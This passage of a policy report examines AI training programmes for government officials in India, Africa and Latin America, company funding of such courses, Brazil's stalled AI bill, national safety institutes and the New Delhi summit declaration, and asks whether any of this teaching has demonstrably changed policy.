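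In December 2025 IIT Madras announced a course for Indian government officials, which its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) developed with Google and Digital Futures Lab. According to IIT Madras (2025), officials will learn how AI works, how to judge a product before buying it, how to spot its risks and limits, and how to follow India's policy frameworks. They will also assess how ready their departments are for AI and look for ways to adopt or improve AI tools. That exercise is practical, but it seems to be based on the assumption that the department should use more AI.

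Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab called government capacity perhaps the most important lever for responsible AI in India, and hoped to take the course to other countries. The announcement gives no target for how many officials will take the course.

A four-month online fellowship for African policymakers ended in February 2026. allAfrica reports that the volunteer-led OpenSchool Initiative ran it in partnership with Microsoft, with contributions from Google and several universities. Of 872 applicants, 70 made the shortlist and 55 finished. The organisers had examined nearly 20,000 comments on AI and digital literacy and found that clear, usable policies were rare, so they had the fellows practise writing them.

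The fellows worked in teams to turn general principles into policy roadmaps and regulatory frameworks for health, justice, farming and other sectors of Ubuntia, an invented African country with a young population and uneven access to digital technology. Using an invented country lets a Kenyan and a Ghanaian work on the same draft without having to criticise their own governments. But the exercise presumably leaves out tariff threats from trading partners and corporate lobbying of parliament, both of which Brazil's legislators have faced.

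The graduates included bankers, chief executives and vice chancellors as well as civil servants, so fewer than 55 people in government took the course. Abba Muhammad Gadanya, who led the project, said people should measure its impact "not by certificates, but by decisions taken in ministries" and other institutions. No such decision appears to be public yet.

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network is closer to a standing discussion group. It brings together policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India, along with a South African research council and GIZ, the German government's development agency. The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes a closed meeting that members held in New Delhi in February 2026 on infrastructure, governance, regulation and safety. Officials can probably speak more frankly in private, but outsiders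 can't tell whether the meeting changed anyone's mind.

Other training concerns data protection, which matters for AI because many systems use personal data. Nanfuka reports that CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, supported training in Madagascar for more than 50 regulators and policymakers from 16 southern African countries. GIZ's *From Policy to Practice* describes a digital fellowship at the African Union and a meeting in June 2026 at which data regulators learned from each other. In 2025 Google commissioned the Global Center to design a training toolkit for Africa's data protection authorities, covering AI accountability, impact assessments, monitoring and disputes. In Latin America, the closest example is the Mexican diploma for staff of human rights institutions.

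| Programme | Closest framing | Main backers | Known effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT Madras course for officials | Responsible use and compliance | Google, India's AI Mission | None reported |
| OpenSchool fellowship | National development, with responsible use | Microsoft, volunteers | None reported |
| Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network | National development | GIZ, a member that also funds the Global Center | A discussion document |
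| Toolkit for data protection authorities | Responsible use and compliance | Google | None reported |

### When companies educate their regulators

Google commissioned the toolkit, which Global Center on AI Governance's *Our Projects* describes as help with resolving disputes, "especially with multinational companies". The company is therefore a likely party to such disputes, and a data protection authority may have to rule on Google's use of personal data.

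This does not make the toolkit bad. An African research centre designed it, and it teaches regulators to handle disputes with large companies, which is unlikely to please those companies. But a trainer who hopes for another commission may find it harder to use Google as the example of a company that broke the law.

Google, which sells cloud computing, also promotes its own policies. Its *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership* urges governments to adopt "Cloud-First" policies, and the Global Center's work for Google included a white paper on cloud policy. According to Connecting Africa's *Google puts forward policy blueprint for AI in Africa*, Google also proposed AI policies for the continent and helped to arrange a gathering of African policymakers with the African Observatory on Responsible AI, one of the Global Center's main projects. Meta's public policy team commissioned a report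 from a working group of experts on how countries in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey could align their AI rules. An official could easily hear the same company's preferences in a policy proposal, at a conference and in a training course, though none of this shows that a company changed a lesson.

Preeti Lobana, who heads Google in India, said at the launch of the Madras course that it was about "more than just technology adoption" and would teach people in government and business to use AI responsibly. A better defence of company-funded training is that regulators need training now and few others are offering to pay for it. But companies tend to fund projects rather than provide lasting budgets. TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* points out that few African administrations have specialised units to audit AI, and argues that building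 them requires lasting budgets, not short rounds of training.

Publishing the whole toolkit would let outsiders check it for omissions. Regulators could also invite a consumer group or a lawyer who has sued a technology company to teach the session on disputes.

### What is taught and what becomes law

The 2026 map of Latin American safety work compares AI laws and bills in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia. All of them follow the EU's AI Act, with levels of risk, prohibited uses, transparency duties and protection for fundamental rights. Peru's rules were the first general ones in the region to become binding. None of the laws or bills has a provision on loss of control or sets a level of computing power above which developers have extra duties. The provisions closest to addressing catastrophic risk are the bans on autonomous weapons in Peru's law and Brazil's bill.

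Most of these texts would be familiar to someone who had taken a course on rights, but they leave out much of what BlueDot teaches. This does not show that rights courses have had more influence, because the legislators took their model from the EU and could have done so even if nobody in their country had taken a course.

Brazil's bill, PL 2338, goes further than the others. It covers general-purpose models, uses the term "systemic risk" and would require reports of serious incidents. The Senate passed it in 2024, after a process that included technical advice and about a dozen public hearings. This gave people with training in AI risk an opportunity to contribute, but it doesn't show which advice affected the bill.

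Brazil's lower house appears not to have voted on the AI bill yet. In June 2026 its speaker, Hugo Motta, wanted agreement with the Senate first, and the deputy in charge of the text had not finished it, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the elections. By October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

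On 23 November the columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, still described the bill as stalled. Leitão blames deputies aligned with technology companies and says the companies' strategy is to delay the vote and then strip the bill of substance. An unfinished draft and an election are simpler explanations for some of the delay, but they don't rule out lobbying.

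American trade pressure is easier to document for a separate bill, which would give Brazil's competition authority more power over the largest platforms. Leitão reports that 20 Republican members of the US Congress asked the White House to make that bill a priority in trade talks. Mann found in *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) that the pressure was growing and that the house had recorded no vote by 1 December. The same pressure may make deputies cautious about regulating AI, but this is a guess.

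The competition bill also shows how hard it is to influence policy through public understanding. Before a vote planned for mid-November, the deputy Nikolas Ferreira published a long post claiming the bill would lead to censorship. Party leaders then took the bill off the agenda, though industry associations had been asking for that too. A course on how platforms work might have helped voters judge the claim, but it would have taken weeks, while a politician with a large following can reach the same voters in an afternoon.

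Startupi noted that companies had to meet strict demands from Brazil's electoral court for the 2026 elections while Congress waited. Teaching judges and court staff might therefore affect the rules sooner than teaching legislators.

In Africa, many of the relevant laws existed before the training. Erforth counts at least 36 African states with data protection rules and describes how the EU exports its regulatory model as a strategic tool. Google's toolkit is for the authorities that enforce such rules, so it cannot be the reason governments passed them, but it may affect how well the rules work. Demand for such training should grow. Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* discusses plans for bodies to regulate AI and for more consistent data protection laws, and both would need trained staff.

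### Safety institutes in India, Kenya and Brazil

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a central hub that works with universities, research institutions and companies. Each partner sets up its own cell and does the work the hub assigns. In May 2025, IndiaAI opened applications to the Indian Institutes of Technology, private colleges with AI programmes, companies and start-ups. An ordinary college with the expertise and equipment could therefore, in principle, host part of the national institute.

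The institute's mandate includes tools and tests for reducing AI risks, guidelines suited to India, training programmes, and preparation for "next-generation AI systems". That preparation could cover loss of control, but the mandate does not mention loss of control. Most of the government's related research concerns present harms and engineering reliability. Rajya Sabha (2024), a record of answers in the upper house of parliament, lists projects on bias, privacy, explainable AI and algorithm audits. It also lists machine unlearning, which IIT Kharagpur teaches in its SafeGen course, so some graduates should already have skills the institute needs.

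According to the same parliamentary answer, the government consulted academics, companies, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's design. The record does not show what the academics recommended or whether the government followed their advice.

Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego. The British government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and Brazil, both much larger than Kenya, are not on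 the list.

Kenya probably owes its place in the network to diplomacy more than to courses. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* quotes Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, on the need for a strong international effort. The rich countries founding the network also had an obvious interest in including an African one. Teaching matters more after a country joins, because it needs people who can run the tests. The network has published guidance on how to choose tests, compare results and find out what a model can really do. The French institute has written about what to do first when time, computing power and staff are short, which would be useful reading for a class in Nairobi.

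Brazil said at the Paris AI summit that it would create an institute focused on environmental uses of AI, according to the 2026 map. Two Brazilian policy organisations have also proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" that would advise rather than regulate. One of them, ITS Rio, helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, so people in the region's safety field are at least writing proposals a government could adopt. When the map appeared, no Latin American government had an operating institute.

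*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, warns that AI safety institutes in the Global South may lack money and staff, and that a worldwide shift from safety towards innovation could leave local risks unaddressed. The international network of AI safety institutes has dropped the word "safety" from its name, which is consistent with that shift, although its members still test advanced AI.

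### What governments agreed in New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit ended in February 2026 with a declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 in total. The version from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89, including India, Bangladesh, Kenya, Brazil and Mexico. Nigeria, South Africa and Argentina are not on that list, although all three have active teaching programmes.

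The section on skills calls for more education, workforce development, public awareness, vocational training and "training of public officials". It takes note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a guide to developing an AI workforce. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that AI companies promised in New Delhi to share usage data, which is meant to give policymakers evidence on jobs and skills.

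On safety, the governments endorsed security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices. The declaration does not mention loss of control. It describes what people should learn in much the same way as the job skills programmes do. It is not binding, though a ministry could use it to justify a budget for training officials.

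The Trusted AI Commons is the best evidence that people who teach AI safety in India may have influenced an international agreement. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. In December 2025, the group and CeRAI held a meeting in Chennai to discuss a shared collection of safety resources, especially for the Global South. The programme in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) lists datasets, tests, tools, good practices and governance protocols as possible contents. Two months later, the summit's declaration described a very similar collection.

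This is a documented route from an academic to an official text, but it doesn't show where the idea came from. The founder of MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI tests, was due to give a keynote in Chennai on an "AI Safety Commons". The programme listed speakers from Microsoft, Infosys and Britain's AI institute, and the working group had a Japanese co-chair. The government presumably chose Ravindran for research and reputation, not for teaching a two-week certificate course. The result was a voluntary platform, which is much easier to agree on than a law.

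### Whether a course has changed a rule

No published case appears to show that a course or its graduates changed an AI law, a national strategy or a safety institute in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. The closest African example is a data governance policy in Liberia. CIPESA, which also trains officials, describes helping the government to write it, including a two-day consultation, with completion due in early 2026 (CIPESA 2025). But CIPESA's direct help with drafting may have mattered more than its training, and much of the content may come from the African Union's data policy framework, which CIPESA was helping Liberia to follow.

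Some claims are too vague to check. *Ashoka at AI Impact Summit 2026*, from Ashoka University, lists one of the university's centres among institutions whose work "helped shape the terrain" for a document called SAHI. Testing that claim would require knowing which idea the centre contributed and who put it in the document.

The Global Center lists 16 appointments of its staff to advisory bodies and academic positions, counting each person separately. Eight are at universities, and the rest are with UN bodies, the World Economic Forum, a professional computing society and similar groups. None is in a national government. These appointments give experts who also teach a chance to be heard, but the Global Center doesn't link any of the posts to a specific rule change.

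Teaching can also help experts work out what to recommend. Abiero's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* draws on masterclasses that Qhala Trust held for policymakers across Africa. Trainers who hear which problems officials struggle with can write more realistic advice, though someone in government still has to adopt it before policy changes.

In several cases, policy seems to influence teaching rather than the other way around. India's government created the AI Mission, which now backs courses for officials and the public. The institute's mandate requires it to run training. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* argues that national strategies set goals that governments cannot meet until public servants have the right tools and knowledge. If so, courses may matter more for carrying out policies than for creating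 them. For example, a procurement officer who rejects an untested hospital chatbot affects patients even if no law mentions it.

Such effects are small enough to check. IIT Madras could ask departments for their AI contracts from the year before and the year after the course, and count how many require testing in local languages or let the department cancel if the system fails. It could compare these counts with those from departments whose staff are still waiting for a place.

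Successive drafts of a law or strategy are better evidence of whether teaching changed it than surveys are. In July 2025 more than 60 people from Lesotho's government, universities, companies and civil society reviewed the country's draft data policy at a workshop that CIPESA supported. If the final policy contains a clause that participants proposed there, and neither the earlier draft nor the African Union's framework has it, the clause probably came from the workshop. OpenSchool could similarly ask each of its 55 graduates for one official document they have worked on since the course, then check each answer with a colleague who did not take it.
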